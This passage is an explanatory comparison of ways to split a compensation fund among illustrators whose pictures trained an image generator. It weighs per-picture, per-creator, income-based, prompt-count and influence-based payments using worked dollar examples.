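| Equally among registered pictures | 300 of 46 million | About $98 |
| Equally among registered creators | 1 of 200,000 | $75 |
| By each creator's income from licensing pictures | $30,000 of $3 billion | $150 |
| By how often users name a creator in a prompt | 20,000 of 50 million prompts | $6,000 |

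Registration multiplies her payment by 50 only because the owners of the other 98% of the pictures get nothing. If they all registered, her payment would fall back to $2. Paying per picture also rewards quantity. Someone who registered a million quickly made images would collect about $320,000, and the society would struggle to tell which ones a generator had made.

An equal payment to each creator avoids that, but a hobbyist with three drawings gets as much as she does. Dividing by income favours people who still have plenty of work. If she loses half of her commissions to generators, her share of the fund falls too, even though she needs it more. Adobe trained its Firefly generator partly on its own stock library. It has paid contributors a bonus based on two of these measures, how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers licensed them.

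Counting prompts gives her the most because in this example she is 80 times as popular as the average registered creator. An illustrator whom nobody names in a prompt would get nothing, even if the model had learned a great deal from her drawings. The method also pays for style, which copyright does not protect. If a service blocked the names of living artists, those artists would get nothing from the fund.

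A fairer-sounding method would pay for each picture's influence on the model. Researchers can estimate that influence, but not yet reliably across billions of pictures. Since a single picture usually has very little influence, most illustrators would probably receive about $2, while the owners of heavily duplicated pictures would receive more.

These sums are far smaller than the roughly $3,000 a book in the *Bartz* settlement over pirated copies. They are also small compared with the income from a lost job. If a generator costs the illustrator one $500 commission a year, a fund that paid the same amount for every picture would need about $3.8 billion to make up for the loss, nearly 13 times what the company earns.
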